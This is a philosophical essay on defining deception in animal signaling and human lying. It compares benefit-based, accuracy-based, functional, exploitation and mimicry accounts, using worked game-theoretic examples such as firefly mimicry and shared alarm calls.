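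Birch finds it hard to imagine the necessary conditions arising elsewhere, and so expects few other examples. In ordinary signaling, the sender knows something about the world that the receiver doesn't. To mislead a receiver for the receiver's own good, the sender must also be better able to judge what the receiver should do, as an experienced adult is with a fledgling that has not yet learned how to respond to alarm calls.

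### Counting relatives as part of the sender

Even a proven cost to the caller might not refute the benefit clause. Artiga and Paternotte explain that their invented alarm call could spread if it saved enough of the caller's relatives to make up for the caller's own loss. They say that the ants' trick would also have to evolve through its effects on kin. Fallis and Lewis count a gain to the sender's genes as a benefit to the sender, so they see no exception here, and they think Skyrms meant to include this kind of benefit.

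As Birch points out, whether such cases count as deception depends on how one measures payoffs. An animal's classical fitness is its own survival and reproduction. Its inclusive fitness also counts its effects on relatives, weighted by how closely they are related. Suppose an alarm call leaves the caller with one fewer offspring on average and allows its full siblings, whose relatedness is one half, to have three more between them. The call's payoff is −1 in classical terms and −1 + ½ × 3 = +0.5 in inclusive terms, so it meets the benefit clause only on the inclusive measure. Biologists define altruism as behavior that lowers the actor's classical fitness, so a clause that uses classical fitness makes altruistic deception impossible by definition.

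The inclusive measure avoids this result, but Birch warns that it is hard to apply to signaling games without counting some benefits twice. An animal's total should include the extra offspring it gives its relatives but leave out the extra offspring its relatives give it, or the same offspring will be counted in two animals' totals. In a signaling game the gain comes from the call and the response together, so it isn't obvious how much of it to credit to the caller.

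If these difficulties can be solved, the clause can admit all four patterns, including the marked queen. It still excludes the nervous bird, whose false alarms help neither itself nor its kin, so it serves the purpose Fallis and Lewis gave it. But it no longer implies that the sender itself benefits. Artiga and Paternotte's invented cases then refute only the classical version.

Birch's discussion of the babblers extends the idea beyond genes. Adults may learn to purr after an alarm instead of inheriting the habit. The habit then persists because it saves fledglings that are likely to learn it when they grow up, whether or not they are related to the caller. This explains the signal's recurrence as well as kinship does, but "benefit to the sender" is an odd name for a benefit that goes to the fledglings. Birch drops the requirement that the sender benefit and asks only that selection has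 maintained the sender's strategy partly because of the benefits of the receiver's response, whichever party gets them.

None of this helps with human lies that bring the liar no gain. In the die game, the senders and receivers took part in separate sessions, and nothing suggests that they were relatives. People may be generous to strangers because their ancestors lived mostly among kin, but that would not show that this particular lie benefited anyone's genes. The dying man in the film acts partly to spare his family grief, but that may not affect how many descendants they leave.

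A defender of the benefit requirement could say that the altruistic liar benefits because he gets what he wants. But then anyone who lies on purpose benefits, since he is trying to bring about something he wants, even if that is only the other person's false belief. The requirement would then exclude no intentional lie, so it would add nothing to a requirement of intent.

Fallis and Lewis's concession that the clause may miss such lies is therefore serious, however rare the lies are, because the condition is supposed to hold in every case. Their own reason for including the clause suggests a solution. An intention to mislead rules out accident just as well as a benefit does, so they could let either one meet the error condition. The clause would then apply to fireflies but not to people who lie on purpose. This would give the definition two parts, whereas Artiga and Paternotte want a single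 account that covers both cases.

### A sender with nothing to gain

A sender may also be indifferent between misleading the receiver and not, as in Game 1, which Fallis and Lewis take from Skyrms. The game again involves females, now of three equally common types, and males who choose where to mate. The female's payoff is listed first.

| | Land | Water | Beach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrestrial female | 2, 10 | 0, 0 | 10, 8 |
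| Amphibious female | 0, 0 | 2, 10 | 10, 8 |
| Aquatic female | 0, 0 | 10, 10 | 0, 0 |

Terrestrial and amphibious females both want to go to the beach. The male gets 10 if he takes a terrestrial female to land or an amphibious one to the water, but nothing if he guesses wrong. Once he knows that a female is not aquatic, the beach guarantees him 8, so he chooses it unless he is more than 80% sure which of the other two types she is.

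In Signaling System 1.1, terrestrial and amphibious females all send signal 1, and aquatic females send signal 2. A male who receives signal 1 is equally likely to be facing a terrestrial or an amphibious female, and he goes to the beach. Every female gets 10. By Skyrms's test, an amphibious female who sends signal 1 deceives the male, because she raises the probability that she is terrestrial from 1/3 to 1/2 and gets 10 instead of the 2 she would get from a fully informed male. Fallis and Lewis disagree, because the signal only rules out the false possibility that she is aquatic.

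Signaling System 1.2 uses three signals.

| | Signal 1 | Signal 2 | Signal 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often terrestrial females send it | 7/9 | 2/9 | never |
| How often amphibious females send it | 2/9 | 7/9 | never |
| How often aquatic females send it | never | never | always |
| The male's best response | beach | beach | water |
| What its sender gets | 10 | 10 | 10 |

When an amphibious female sends signal 1 in System 1.2, the probability the male assigns to her true type falls from 1/3 to 2/9, the same misleading shift as in System 3.2. She gets 10, but she would also have got 10 by sending signal 2, which raises that probability, or in System 1.1, where no signal misleads anyone. Fallis and Lewis still count signal 1 in System 1.2 as deceptive.

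Fallis and Lewis argue that the misleading signal is not accidental, because System 1.2 is an equilibrium and gives every female the highest payoff in the game. The females cannot be worse off than they were before, and they do much better than the average of 4.7 they would get if each revealed her type. Fallis and Lewis acknowledge that the share of females who send signal 1 neither grows nor shrinks under the replicator dynamics. They also consider the objection that the population might have ended up in System 1.2 rather than System 1.1 by chance. They reply that many equilibria of this game involve misleading signals. If both types send signal 1 between a fifth and four fifths of the time, and otherwise send signal 2, signal 1 misleads at equilibrium whenever terrestrial females send it more than twice as often as amphibious ones.

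Misleading equilibria are common. If we give equal weight to every mixture of signals 1 and 2 that keeps the males going to the beach, then in four ninths of them at least one type of female sends a signal that lowers the probability of her true type. But this shows only that a population that reaches one of these mixtures by chance will often have misleading signals. The females get the same payoffs in the other five ninths, so payoffs do not favor the misleading mixtures.

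Comparing System 1.2 with full disclosure doesn't supply the missing explanation either. In a population where every female reveals her type, an amphibious female who sends the terrestrial signal goes to land and gets 0 instead of 2. A terrestrial female who sends either of the other signals also gets 0. No female can do better by changing her signal, so full disclosure is an equilibrium too, though a poor one, and selection on the females doesn't move the population from there toward System 1.2.

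Selection also does not keep the population in System 1.2. The two rates can drift without changing anyone's payoff until the males are more than 80% sure what each signal means, and they are already 78% sure. Above 80%, a male who receives signal 1 goes to land, and one who receives signal 2 goes to the water. Each female then does best to send the signal typical of her own type, and the population moves to full disclosure.

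Fallis and Lewis could have given a better argument for their verdict. Suppose the amphibious females all gave up signal 1 and always sent signal 2, while the terrestrial females carried on as before. A male who received signal 2 would be about 82% sure that the sender was amphibious, so he would take her to the water, where an amphibious female gets a payoff of 2 instead of 10. As a group, then, amphibious females gain a lot by sending the misleading signal some of the time.

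Each amphibious female gets 10 whichever signal she sends, however, so one who never sends signal 1 loses nothing, and selection among individual females does not sustain its use. The group's gain does not depend on misleading anyone with signal 1 either. The amphibious females need to send it at least a ninth of the time to keep the males unsure about signal 2. But if they send it more than seven eighteenths of the time, it no longer lowers the probability of their true type, and they still get 10. They benefit from the males' uncertainty, which System 1.1 produces equally well without a misleading signal. Fallis and Lewis require that the misleading itself be no accident, so by their own standard they have not shown that signal 1 deceives.

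## A selected function to mislead in place of benefit

Fallis and Lewis use the sender's payoffs to show that a misleading signal is not accidental, whereas Artiga and Paternotte use the signal's function. On their account, a false alarm is deceptive when its function is to mislead, in the same sense that a heart's function is to pump blood. Natural selection gives animal signals their functions, and a speaker's intention can give a sentence its function, so one definition might cover both animal deception and lying.

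### What gives something a function

A working heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only pumping is its function. Artiga and Paternotte explain the difference with the etiological theory of function, which defines a trait's function as the effect that explains why the trait exists. Animals have hearts because their ancestors' hearts pumped blood. The noise was a by-product that did not benefit those ancestors. A diseased heart that can no longer pump still has the function of pumping, because it has the same history as a healthy one.

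Artifacts get their functions from their makers. A screwdriver's function is to drive screws because someone designed it to do that, even if nobody ever uses it.

A trait's function can also change. Feathers, for example, regulated body temperature before they were used for flight. Godfrey-Smith's "modern history" theory, which Artiga and Paternotte adopt, therefore counts as functions only the effects that explain why selection has recently maintained a trait. The theory fits deceptive signals well, since they often take over an older honest signal and may not last long before their targets evolve defenses. But Artiga and Paternotte grant that there may be no principled way to decide how recent the selection has to be.

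### The definition and four cases

Artiga and Paternotte call a state deceptive if and only if it meets two conditions. It must have the etiological function of causing a misinformative state or of keeping someone from acquiring a particular piece of information, and it must actually lead to a misinformative state. The deceptive state can be a call, a posture, a color pattern or a sentence. The misinformative state is the resulting error in the target. Artiga and Paternotte let the reader choose a theory of what makes it an error, and Skyrms's measure would work.

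A capuchin that gives an alarm call because it wrongly believes a predator is near misinforms its group, so its call meets the second condition. But the call fails the first condition, since monkeys have alarm calls only because these calls have often enough carried information about real predators. This is true whatever the caller gained or lost on the day, so the first condition also excludes the frightened monkey that benefited only because its rival happened to turn up at the right moment.

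The thieving capuchin is a difficult case because its false alarm sounds the same as a real one. If alarm calls exist because they warn, the thief's call would seem to have the function of warning too. The alarm game supports this argument. A bird that never called would have an average payoff of 1.6. Calling whenever a predator is near raises the average to 1.8, and adding false alarms in a tenth of safe moments raises it to 1.88. About 70% of the sender's gain from calling thus comes from honest warnings, so the function of the call as a whole is mainly to warn.

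The right verdict depends on a narrower trait, the habit of calling when there is food and no predator. The thief gains 0.08 from that habit, all of it because the listeners are mistaken, so the habit's function is to mislead. Dividing the behavior need not be arbitrary. If some callers steal and others don't, selection can act on that difference, and the habit has its own evolutionary history. But if callers differed only in their overall jumpiness, which produced both true and false alarms, there would be no separate habit of false alarms to assign a function to.

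This account handles camouflage more easily than definitions based on signaling games do. The sea dragon, a relative of the seahorse, looks like seaweed. According to a definition that many biologists accept, a signal works because the receiver's response to it has also evolved, but a predator that swims past a sea dragon is not making a response that evolved for meeting sea dragons. If camouflage isn't a signal, a definition of deceptive signals leaves it out. Artiga and Paternotte include it because the sea dragon's shape has the function of causing an error. Camouflage may make a predator miss an animal, take it for something else, or misjudge its outline, speed or direction. Their account also covers passion flowers that grow imitation butterfly eggs. *Heliconius* butterflies, whose larvae eat the plant, avoid places that already have eggs.

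Artiga and Paternotte's definition may include too much. Some parasites of the genus *Microphallus* affect the nervous system of small crustaceans and make them swim at the surface, where predators can catch them more easily. If the parasite did this by giving its host a false impression of the host's location, the definition would count the parasite as a deceiver, although it would have interfered with the host's nervous system instead of fooling it. In a note, they acknowledge a similar objection by the philosopher James Mahon, who requires that a false belief come about in a normal way, and say that a full theory might have to take this into account.

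Their example of a human lie is Bill Clinton's denial that he had sexual relations with "that woman". His intention gave the sentence the function of producing a false belief. He deceived only those who believed him, because the second condition requires success. If everyone had seen through the denial, it would have been only an attempt at deception. Similarly, a sea dragon that a predator spots at once has the function of misleading but has not deceived that predator.

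### Why deceivers usually gain anyway

Artiga and Paternotte accept that deceivers tend to gain and their targets to lose, and they derive this tendency from two further assumptions. Targets tend to lose because false information usually leads to worse decisions, and deceivers tend to gain because a trait usually acquires a function by having effects that benefit its bearer. Both assumptions are empirical generalizations that allow exceptions, so altruistic and spiteful deception remain possible.

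They think that adding a fitness benefit to the definition would be redundant, because saying that a trait has the function of misleading already implies that selection favored it for that effect. They also suggest why biologists came to think of the benefit as part of the definition. Biologists in the field look for false signals that benefit the sender and harm the receiver, because nearly all cases of deception fit that description. But a feature that reliably helps biologists find deception need not be part of its definition.

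Artiga and Paternotte have removed payoffs from the definition of deception, but biologists still need them as evidence when they study non-human animals. In these animals, selection can give a signal the function of misleading only if misleading helped the signal to spread, either through the sender's own offspring or through its relatives. A biologist who wants to show that a call has this function must therefore show that callers or their kin did better because listeners made mistakes. Artiga and Paternotte's account does change which payoffs matter, because a gain counts only if it came from misleading and helped to maintain the trait, and the present sender doesn't have to gain at all.

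### Benefit as one source of the function

Fallis (2015), in *What Is Disinformation?*, proposed a similar definition before he worked with Lewis on signaling. He takes disinformation to be information that is likely to create false beliefs, and not by accident. He considers two ways to define "not by accident". One requires that the source intend the information to mislead, which excludes animals' false alarms and conspiracy theories spread by people who sincerely believe them. The other requires that the source systematically benefit when the information misleads, which excludes lies that don't benefit the liar.

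Together, the two conditions seem to cover every case, including the altruistic lies that trouble Fallis and Lewis. But Fallis thinks that a definition with two independent criteria suggests two separate phenomena. He prefers to define disinformation as misleading information that has the function of misleading someone. Information can acquire this function in at least two ways. A lie gets it from the liar's intention, as a screwdriver gets its function from its designer's intention. A false alarm gets it in something like the way a heart gets its function, because a free meal after each false alarm reinforces the behavior. The sender's benefit is therefore still one source of the function.

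| | Does the source intend it to be misleading? | Does the source systematically gain from its being misleading? | Does it have the function of misleading? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lie that gets the liar out of trouble | yes | yes | yes |
| Lie that brings the liar nothing | yes | no | yes, from the intention |
| Squirrel's false alarm that clears the food | no | yes | yes, from the benefit |
| The *Chicago Tribune*'s mistaken report that Dewey had beaten Truman | no | no | no |
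| Satirical story that a few readers believe | no | no | no |

A critic could reply that the definition still has two parts, now contained in the word "function". Fallis borrows a dictionary's definition of a function as the action for which a thing is "particularly fitted or employed", which itself has two parts. The etiological theory gives a better answer, because it lets the misleading effect explain why the signal is there in both kinds of case. Past errors by listeners explain the squirrel's present call, and the error the liar expects to cause explains his lie. Although the mechanisms differ, this shared form of explanation makes the definition more unified than a list of two conditions.

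Fallis's example of a lie that doesn't benefit the liar is weak. Patients often lie to their doctors about diet, exercise or medication, and may get the wrong treatment as a result. But they lie to avoid embarrassment, and they usually succeed. Fallis counts "You look great!" as benefiting the speaker because it makes a social situation less awkward, and the patient gains something similar. This immediate relief could reinforce the lying even if the treatment later does harm. The altruistic lies in the previous section are better examples because the liar may not get even that relief.

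Conspiracy theorists raise a different problem. Fallis argues that it is no accident when their claims mislead people, because websites and media outlets that promote them attract more readers who find them convincing. But a website earns as much from a visitor who comes to laugh as from one who believes the claims. If most of the income came from visitors who were merely entertained, misleading people would be a regular side effect of the entertainment that brings in money, as the heart's thump is a side effect of pumping blood. Whether such a site has the function of misleading therefore depends on whether it would lose its audience if people stopped believing it.

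Information can also acquire the function of misleading after it is published. Fallis compares this to a stapler, which can acquire the function of holding a door open when someone starts using it as a doorstop. Similarly, a satirical story would become disinformation if its editors seriously defended it as true. This fits the idea behind modern-history functions, since what matters is why the story is still in circulation.

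He goes further and says that information may become disinformation when its source sees that it is misleading people and could correct it but doesn't. An etiological theorist should accept this only in some cases. An editor who leaves an error online because the false story is useful has given it a function, and it now stays up because it misleads. An editor who is too lazy to correct the error may be just as much at fault, but the story would stay up whether or not it misled anyone.

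Some philosophers would drop the function altogether. Simion (2023), in *Knowledge and Disinformation*, denies that disinformation must have the function of misleading, or even that it must be misleading. She defines it as content with a disposition to generate ignorance in the context in which someone communicates it. An honest mistake could then qualify, so her definition gives up the distinction between cheating and being wrong, which the error condition is supposed to protect. That may be acceptable for disinformation if the aim is to describe what harms an audience, but not for deception, which depends on that distinction.

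### Misleading without intending to

If function replaces intention, people may deceive others without intending to. Krstić (2025) accepts this consequence in *A Functional Analysis of Self-Deception*, which builds on work by Fallis and by Artiga and Paternotte. He had already applied the functional account to deception between people in his paper with the example of the low-ranking monkey's leopard alarm. The 2025 paper extends it to self-deception.

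Krstić distinguishes the function of a behavior from its result. When the hog-nosed snake feigns death, the function is to mislead, and the result is that the predator goes away. Someone who lies about an investment to get your money intends both. A *Photuris* female has no such intention. At most, she flashes because food tends to arrive when she does. Krstić thinks that some people are like her, aiming at a result without knowing that they get it by misleading others.

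Krstić's example is the use of belladonna by women in Renaissance Venice. An extract of the plant widened their pupils, which people considered beautiful. He cites modern research showing that pupils widen most when a person looks at someone sexually stimulating. He infers that large pupils attracted men by creating a false, subconscious impression that the woman was sexually receptive. The women could not have known this and thought wide pupils were beautiful in themselves, so they did not intend to mislead anyone. In his view they still deceived, because the practice worked by misleading.

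This verdict depends on the psychology being right. If men simply liked large dark eyes, the false impression would be a by-product, like the heart's thump. The example also doesn't favor function over benefit, because the women gained from looking attractive, and Krstić notes that the standard definition also counts them as deceivers. Only the requirement of intention excludes them.

It is also unclear why the function should be to mislead, when the snake needs to be left alone. Krstić holds that a thing's function is its nearest effect, so the heart's function is to beat, and circulation is only a result. This rule seems to stop too early, because the nearest effect of a firefly's flash is that light reaches the male's eyes, and his error comes later. Artiga, with other colleagues, has rejected the rule.

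A simpler answer is that each step in a chain can be a function if the final benefit depended on it. In one of Fallis's examples, men hunting Saint Athanasius failed to recognize him and asked him where Athanasius was. He truthfully replied, "Not far away." His ultimate purpose was to escape, but he could escape only by misleading them, so his answer had the function of misleading. The snake's performance has the same function because a predator that saw through it would have no reason to leave.

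### Deceiving oneself

Self-deception is a harder test for the definition, because it is difficult to explain if deception requires an intention to deceive. To deceive yourself intentionally, you would have to believe the truth as the deceiver and its opposite as the victim. You would also have to hide your own plan from yourself. Many philosophers avoid these paradoxes by dropping the requirement of intention. In an example by the philosopher Alfred Mele, Sid wants his classmate Roz to love him. When she refuses to date him and reminds him that she has a boyfriend, he decides that she is playing hard to get. Mele regards this as self-deception, since Sid's desire has distorted his reading of the evidence. Krstić objects that Mele has described only a mistake, and that nobody deceives by mistake.

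Krstić's own definition has three conditions. The person does something under the influence of a desire, an emotion or an interest, or as part of a strategy that may be unconscious. In that context, the function of doing it is to mislead. Because of this function, the person ends up with a misleading view of the matter. Krstić agrees with Mele that Sid deceives himself, but for a different reason. Sid is rationalizing, and Krstić thinks it fairly uncontroversial that rationalizations function to mislead.

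Sid's behavior is the same on both accounts, and Krstić counts it as deception because of this claim about function. He admits that the claim is harder to support in other cases. For example, a man may believe that his wife loves him although all the evidence is that she married him for his money. He may be ignoring unpleasant facts, but that could be an involuntary reaction to stress or a choice not to know. Krstić replies that defining a phenomenon and finding ways to identify it are separate tasks. That is reasonable in general, but here the function is the only thing that separates self-deception from wishful error. Without independent evidence of the behavior's function, it will be hard to tell which of the two a given case is.

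Krstić denies that self-deceivers must benefit. He imagines parents who convince themselves that they are to blame for their child's death, although the child died of leukemia. The belief seems to bring them only pain, so a theory that explains self-deception by its benefit to the self-deceiver would have trouble accounting for this case. Krstić argues that such a harmful tendency could persist because selection takes time and a society may tolerate or compensate for harmful traits.

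This explains why the tendency has not disappeared, but not where the function of misleading came from. Krstić takes functions to come from natural selection or some comparable process, so unless an intention is at work, misleading must have benefited somebody at some point. He could say that the function belongs to a more general habit, such as inventing explanations for painful events. If those explanations usually reduce distress by misleading the person who invents them, the habit has the function of misleading even in the rare case where the explanation makes things worse. The snake's performance likewise misleads animals that were never a threat to it. On this reading, the parents don't benefit from deceiving themselves, but their habit exists because it benefited others, or benefited them on other occasions.

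### Whether the definition is circular

Artiga and Paternotte define deception partly in terms of misinformation, which some philosophers define in terms of function. On one such theory, a state misinforms when the mechanism that produces it has the function of producing it under a certain condition, and that condition does not hold. Combined with this theory, their definition of deception uses the notion of function twice, so it may seem circular. Artiga and Paternotte reply that the two functions are consistent because one belongs to the deceptive signal and the other to the receiver.

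Fireflies show how deception can be defined by a signal's selected function to mislead instead of by benefit to the sender. A *Photinus* male has a mechanism that sends him toward certain flashes. Its function is to do so when a female of his own genus is there, because only those flights gave his ancestors offspring. When a *Photuris* female triggers the mechanism, no *Photinus* female is there, so he is in error. Her flash has the function of causing that error because the males it lured fed her ancestors. This definition of deception isn't circular, because the male's error can be described without the idea of deception.

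The functional theory also changes which signals count as misleading. Once the males have adapted to the presence of predators, Fallis and Lewis's accuracy test no longer counts the predator's flash as misleading, as the first section explained. On the functional theory the male is still in error, because the mechanism has responded and no mate is there. But Artiga and Paternotte don't commit themselves to this theory. Someone who combines their definition with Skyrms's measure gets his verdicts on misinformation, including the disputed one that a signal which has to serve for two states misinforms. Because their definition leaves this choice open, it avoids a long argument about information but doesn't settle some cases of deception.

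### A lie that nobody has told before

The philosopher David Livingstone Smith, who gives a functional account of self-deception, follows Ruth Millikan in holding that a thing has a function only if it is a copy of earlier things. So a one-off intention, which copies nothing earlier, cannot give anything a function. He concludes that his theory supports the view that self-deception is not intentional. Artiga and Paternotte consider his notion of function too narrow because it leaves out intentional deception.

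Their own version requires only that the effect explain why the thing exists, and an intention can explain that immediately, as with the unused screwdriver. An artificial heart, an example Fallis uses for a different purpose, has the function of pumping blood because its designers intended it to. The first one ever built therefore had that function before any had pumped blood. For the same reason, a lie that nobody has told before can have the function of misleading, no matter how long the intention lasts.

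The reply works, but then a new lie has the function of misleading only in the sense that the speaker intended it to mislead. The functional account therefore agrees with the traditional one about deliberate lies, and can differ from it only where there is no intention to mislead. In those cases the function has to come from something else, such as selection or learning, both of which require repeated success.

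This makes it hard to include the animals that Artiga and Paternotte most want to include. They object that requiring systematic benefit rules out one-shot deception by monkeys and apes, and they claim that functions allow all primates to count as deceivers without our having to decide what their minds are like. But if an ape misleads another only once, without intending to and without having succeeded with the trick before, nothing gives the act a function. Yeroen, a chimpanzee at Arnhem Zoo, repeated his limp, so learning may have given it a function after it first worked. The first limp was deceptive only if he intended to mislead his rival, and the functional account was supposed to avoid the question of whether chimpanzees can have such intentions.

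## Accounts built on exploitation and mimicry

Artiga and Paternotte's functional definition does not specify what makes a state misinformative. Birch objects that if Skyrms's measure is used for this, the definition counts animals as deceivers even when they are informing one another as well as they can.

### One call for two predators

Suppose a species of bird has one alarm call for both hawks and snakes, and hiding in a thorn bush works fairly well against either. A hawk is near 20% of the time, a snake 10%, and neither the rest of the time. The birds call whenever a hawk or a snake is near, so a call raises the probability of a hawk from 0.2 to 2/3 and that of a snake from 0.1 to 1/3. If one of the two predators were always near, the birds would always call, and the call would carry no information.

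When the call is given for a snake, listeners learn something useful and hide. But the call also raises the probability of a hawk that isn't there, so by Skyrms's criterion it is misinformation. A call given for a hawk is misinformation too, because it raises the probability of a snake. Selection has kept the call because of the state it produces in listeners, and that state is misinformative every time. Birch concludes that the functional definition, on this reading, wrongly counts the call as deceptive. He attributes the call's ambiguity to an information bottleneck, meaning the birds have fewer signals than they need.

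Skyrms's own definition handles this example correctly because of its benefit clause. The caller gains nothing from its neighbors' uncertainty, since it would do at least as well if they knew which predator was near.

Artiga and Paternotte could give a similar answer. Selection favors the call because it reveals danger, and the extra probability it gives to the absent predator is a by-product, like the sound of a heartbeat. On this view, a signal can have the function of producing a state that happens to be misinformative without having the function of misinforming. This seems to answer the objection, but in a later paper they accept the objection and revise their definition instead.

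### Four conditions for exploitation

Birch's own definition relies on exploitation, by which he means that the sender takes advantage of a response that the receiver has because of some other situation. A signal sent in a given state of the world is deceptive if and only if it meets four conditions:

- (a) Sending it in that state elicits some behavior from the receiver.
- (b) The receiver behaves this way because the behavior benefits receivers in a different state, whose probability the signal raises, and not because it benefits them in the actual state.
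- (c) The sender sends the signal in that state as part of a strategy.
- (d) Selection has maintained the strategy at least partly because of the payoffs from the receiver's behavior in that state.

| | Shared alarm call, given for a snake | *Photuris* flash to a *Photinus* male | Nervous bird's false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Elicits a behavior | yes, hiding | yes, approaching | yes, fleeing |
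| (b) Exploits a response to another state | no, hiding also pays when there is a snake | yes, approaching pays when a mate flashes | yes, fleeing pays when there is a hawk |
| (c) Belongs to a strategy | yes | yes | arguably |
| (d) Selection maintains the strategy because of the response | yes | yes, the female gets a meal | no |

Birch drops the requirement that the sender benefit because he considers it a heavy-handed way to capture the strategic side of deception. A strategy, in the biologist's sense, is a pattern of behavior that can pass down the generations by inheritance or learning. Selection can maintain such a pattern even if it doesn't benefit the animal that carries it out. Birch still needs to exclude accidents, and condition (c) rules out slips that belong to no pattern, which behavioral ecologists have no interest in explaining. Condition (d) excludes responses that are side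 effects of a strategy with an unrelated purpose.

The example of the nervous bird suggests that (d) matters most in excluding such cases. The bird's false alarm arguably follows from a rule, "call when something looks like a hawk", so (c) may not exclude it. But selection has kept the rule because neighbors flee from real hawks, and their needless flights have not helped to preserve it. Birch acknowledges that (d) in effect requires the strategy to have the function of eliciting the response, which brings his account close to Artiga and Paternotte's. He avoids the word "function" because not everyone accepts a theory that ties function to recent selection.

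Birch explains condition (b) as the absence of any feedback, through selection or learning, from what receivers do in the actual state. Taken literally, this would exclude the fireflies, because *Photuris* females eat males that respond, which selects against responding. He must mean that no such feedback has helped to sustain the response.

The condition also makes it hard for a deception to keep benefiting its receivers. If the response helps them in the actual state, as approaching an adult after an alarm may help young pied babblers, selection should favor receivers that respond. Their gain in that state becomes part of the reason for the response, and the signal stops being deceptive by Birch's test. Birch could avoid this result only if each generation acquired the response entirely from the other state.

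### The firefly and the accuracy test

Biologists treat *Photuris* as a core example of deception, so Birch objects that Fallis and Lewis's accuracy test excludes the predator's flash once males have adapted to it. Fallis and Lewis consider two ways to avoid this result. One is to stop requiring that a misleading signal make the receiver's probabilities less accurate, but then a look under the street performer's empty cup could count as misleading. The other is to count someone as a deceiver for merely preventing another person from becoming better informed. Several writers on deception accept this, but Fallis and Lewis think it describes keeping someone in the dark, not deceiving them.

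On the accuracy test, whether a predator's flash deceives the male depends on how often predators flash, even though the predator eats him either way. In the imaginary forest of *Maybe Lying Can't Exist?!*, if predators always flash, a flash doubles the male's probability that a predator is present, so it doesn't count as deceptive. If predators flash in fewer than 40% of their chances, while mates always do, a flash lowers that probability, so a predator's flash misleads him by any measure.

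A signal can mislead even in equilibrium. In an example from Shea and colleagues, females want to mate only with high-quality males, and a courtship display costs low-quality males more. If a quarter of the males are high-quality, the population can settle into an equilibrium in which all of them display, along with a third of the low-quality males. A female who sees the display is then equally likely to be facing either kind. If the male is in fact low-quality, his display has lowered the probability that he is from 3/4 to 1/2, and Fallis and Lewis agree that it misleads her.

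The verdict on the firefly also depends on the measure of accuracy, although Fallis and Lewis hold that nothing in their paper depends on which measure is right. The Brier rule, one of the best known, adds up the squared differences between the probabilities and the truth, which is 1 for the actual state and 0 for the others, so a lower total is better. Suppose that half the patches hold a mate, a tenth hold a predator and the rest are empty, and that mates and predators always flash. When a predator flashes, the male's total rises from 1.22 to 1.39, because the flash rules out an empty patch and most of that probability goes to the absent mate. The flash therefore misleads him by the Brier rule, but it informs him by the logarithmic rule, which depends only on the probability of the true state. Fallis and Lewis could reject the Brier rule for this reason, since they hold that eliminating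 a false possibility is always progress, but their verdict on the firefly would then depend on the choice of rule.

Birch complains that it is unclear what to say when the rules disagree, and how a biologist in the field would apply any of them. A reader of Davis's essay illustrated the first difficulty with an example. Someone is looking for an object that may lie north, south, east or west. Two thirds of witnesses point the right way, and the rest point the opposite way. If the object is in the north and a hostile witness says "south", the seeker's probability for north rises from 1/4 to 1/3, but his probability for south rises to 2/3, so he walks directly away from the object. His probabilities have improved by the logarithmic rule and got worse by the Brier rule.

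Fallis and Lewis (2021), in *Animal deception and the content of signals*, try to explain how mimicry misleads its victim even though, as they describe it, the victim correctly learns that it is dealing with either the real thing or a mimic. They propose a new account of a signal's propositional content, the proposition about the world that the signal conveys. On this account, a signal can mislead the victim by conveying a falsehood, even if it also makes the victim's probabilities more accurate.

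An earlier account by Shea and colleagues shows how a theory of content can do this. It compares each player's payoff with a baseline, which is what that player would get if the receiver acted as well as he could without a signal. The content of a signal is the set of states in which sending it leaves both players above their baselines. Suppose a male firefly would stay away if he saw no flash. Approaching a flash leaves both parties better off only if the flasher is a mate, so the flash means that a mate is there, and it is false when a predator produces it. The shared alarm call leaves both parties better off whether it is for a hawk or a snake, so its content is "hawk or snake", which is true in either case.

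In Shea and colleagues' theory, the joint gain of sender and receiver fixes a signal's content, so a sender could convey false content without gaining. They also require that the sender gain and the receiver lose for a signal to be deceptive, and Birch points out that false content alone would allow altruistic deception. He objects that their theory assigns definite content only at equilibrium, so it can't cover deception in a population that is still changing. *Propositional Content in Signalling Systems* (Birch 2014) took a signal's content to be the information it would carry at the nearest separating equilibrium, where each state has its own signal. That allows false content away from equilibrium. But Birch now thinks that animal signals have false propositional content only in special circumstances, so he leaves it out of his definition of deception.

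### Deception as a kind of mimicry

Artiga and Paternotte (2023), in *Deception as Mimicry*, explain deception in terms of false content. In mimicry, an organism comes to resemble a model, as some harmless snakes resemble venomous coral snakes. On their definition, a trait mimics a trait of the model if and only if its function is to cause in a receiver the same representational state as the model's trait, by being a partial copy of the model. The mimicry is deceptive if the state it has the function of causing is false. A representational state can be very simple, as long as it is about something and can be accurate or inaccurate. The function of a *Photuris* flash, for example, is to put a male into the state that a *Photinus* female's flash would cause, and that state is false because no *Photinus* female is there.

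Biologists more often treat mimicry as a kind of deception. Artiga and Paternotte instead treat deception as a kind of mimicry, because they think some mimicry is honest. Monarch and viceroy butterflies both taste bad, and both benefit from looking alike, because a bird that learns to avoid one also avoids the other. The bird can't tell which butterfly it is seeing, but Artiga and Paternotte think the resemblance only hides part of the truth. A harmless mimic would also gain from such a resemblance, so a gain to the mimic can't be what makes mimicry deceptive.

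Requiring false content also lets Artiga and Paternotte answer Birch, as well as Fallis and Lewis, who raised a similar objection in 2021. If a misinformative state had to be a false belief, nobody could deceive an insect that lacks beliefs, and if Skyrms's measure defined it, even a monarch would misinform a bird, because its wings raise the probability that it is a viceroy. Artiga and Paternotte avoid both results by requiring a false representational state. They now deny that hiding the truth is enough for deception, so a signal that merely leaves two possibilities open does not count as deceptive on their account.

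This reply depends on what the receiver's state represents. If a bird that sees a viceroy represents it as a monarch, the state is false and the viceroy is a deceiver. For the reply to work, the bird's state has to represent something like "bad to eat". The male firefly's state can't represent "mate or predator", because then it would be true. Artiga and Paternotte suggest several theories of content and require only that a theory assign false content in cases of deception. But if we choose a theory because it gives the right answer about fireflies, we can't then cite it as evidence that fireflies deceive.

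Requiring a partial copy would exclude a parasite that gave its host a false impression by interfering with the host's nervous system, a case their earlier definition seemed to include. It also excludes color patterns that break up an animal's outline without resembling anything, although their earlier paper counted camouflage as deceptive when it makes predators misjudge an outline. They extend the idea to new lies by allowing the model being copied to be something that has never existed. The caterpillar of the moth *Hemeroplanes triptolemus* looks like a snake but like no particular species of snake, and a liar's new sentence copies what an honest speaker would say if it were true. If a model can be this abstract, the requirement excludes very little in language.

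Skyrms and most of his critics start from signaling games, and Artiga and Paternotte also object to this approach. They argue that a stick insect doesn't send signals any more than a branch does. They admit that this isn't decisive, since a theorist could treat such cases as marginal, and they report that Fallis and Lewis treat twigs as "degenerate senders". Artiga and Paternotte's main worry is that a game contains states, signals, acts and payoffs but usually nothing that stands for how the receiver represents the world. They think theorists who begin with games therefore tend to define deception by gains and losses, when what matters is that the receiver misrepresents something.

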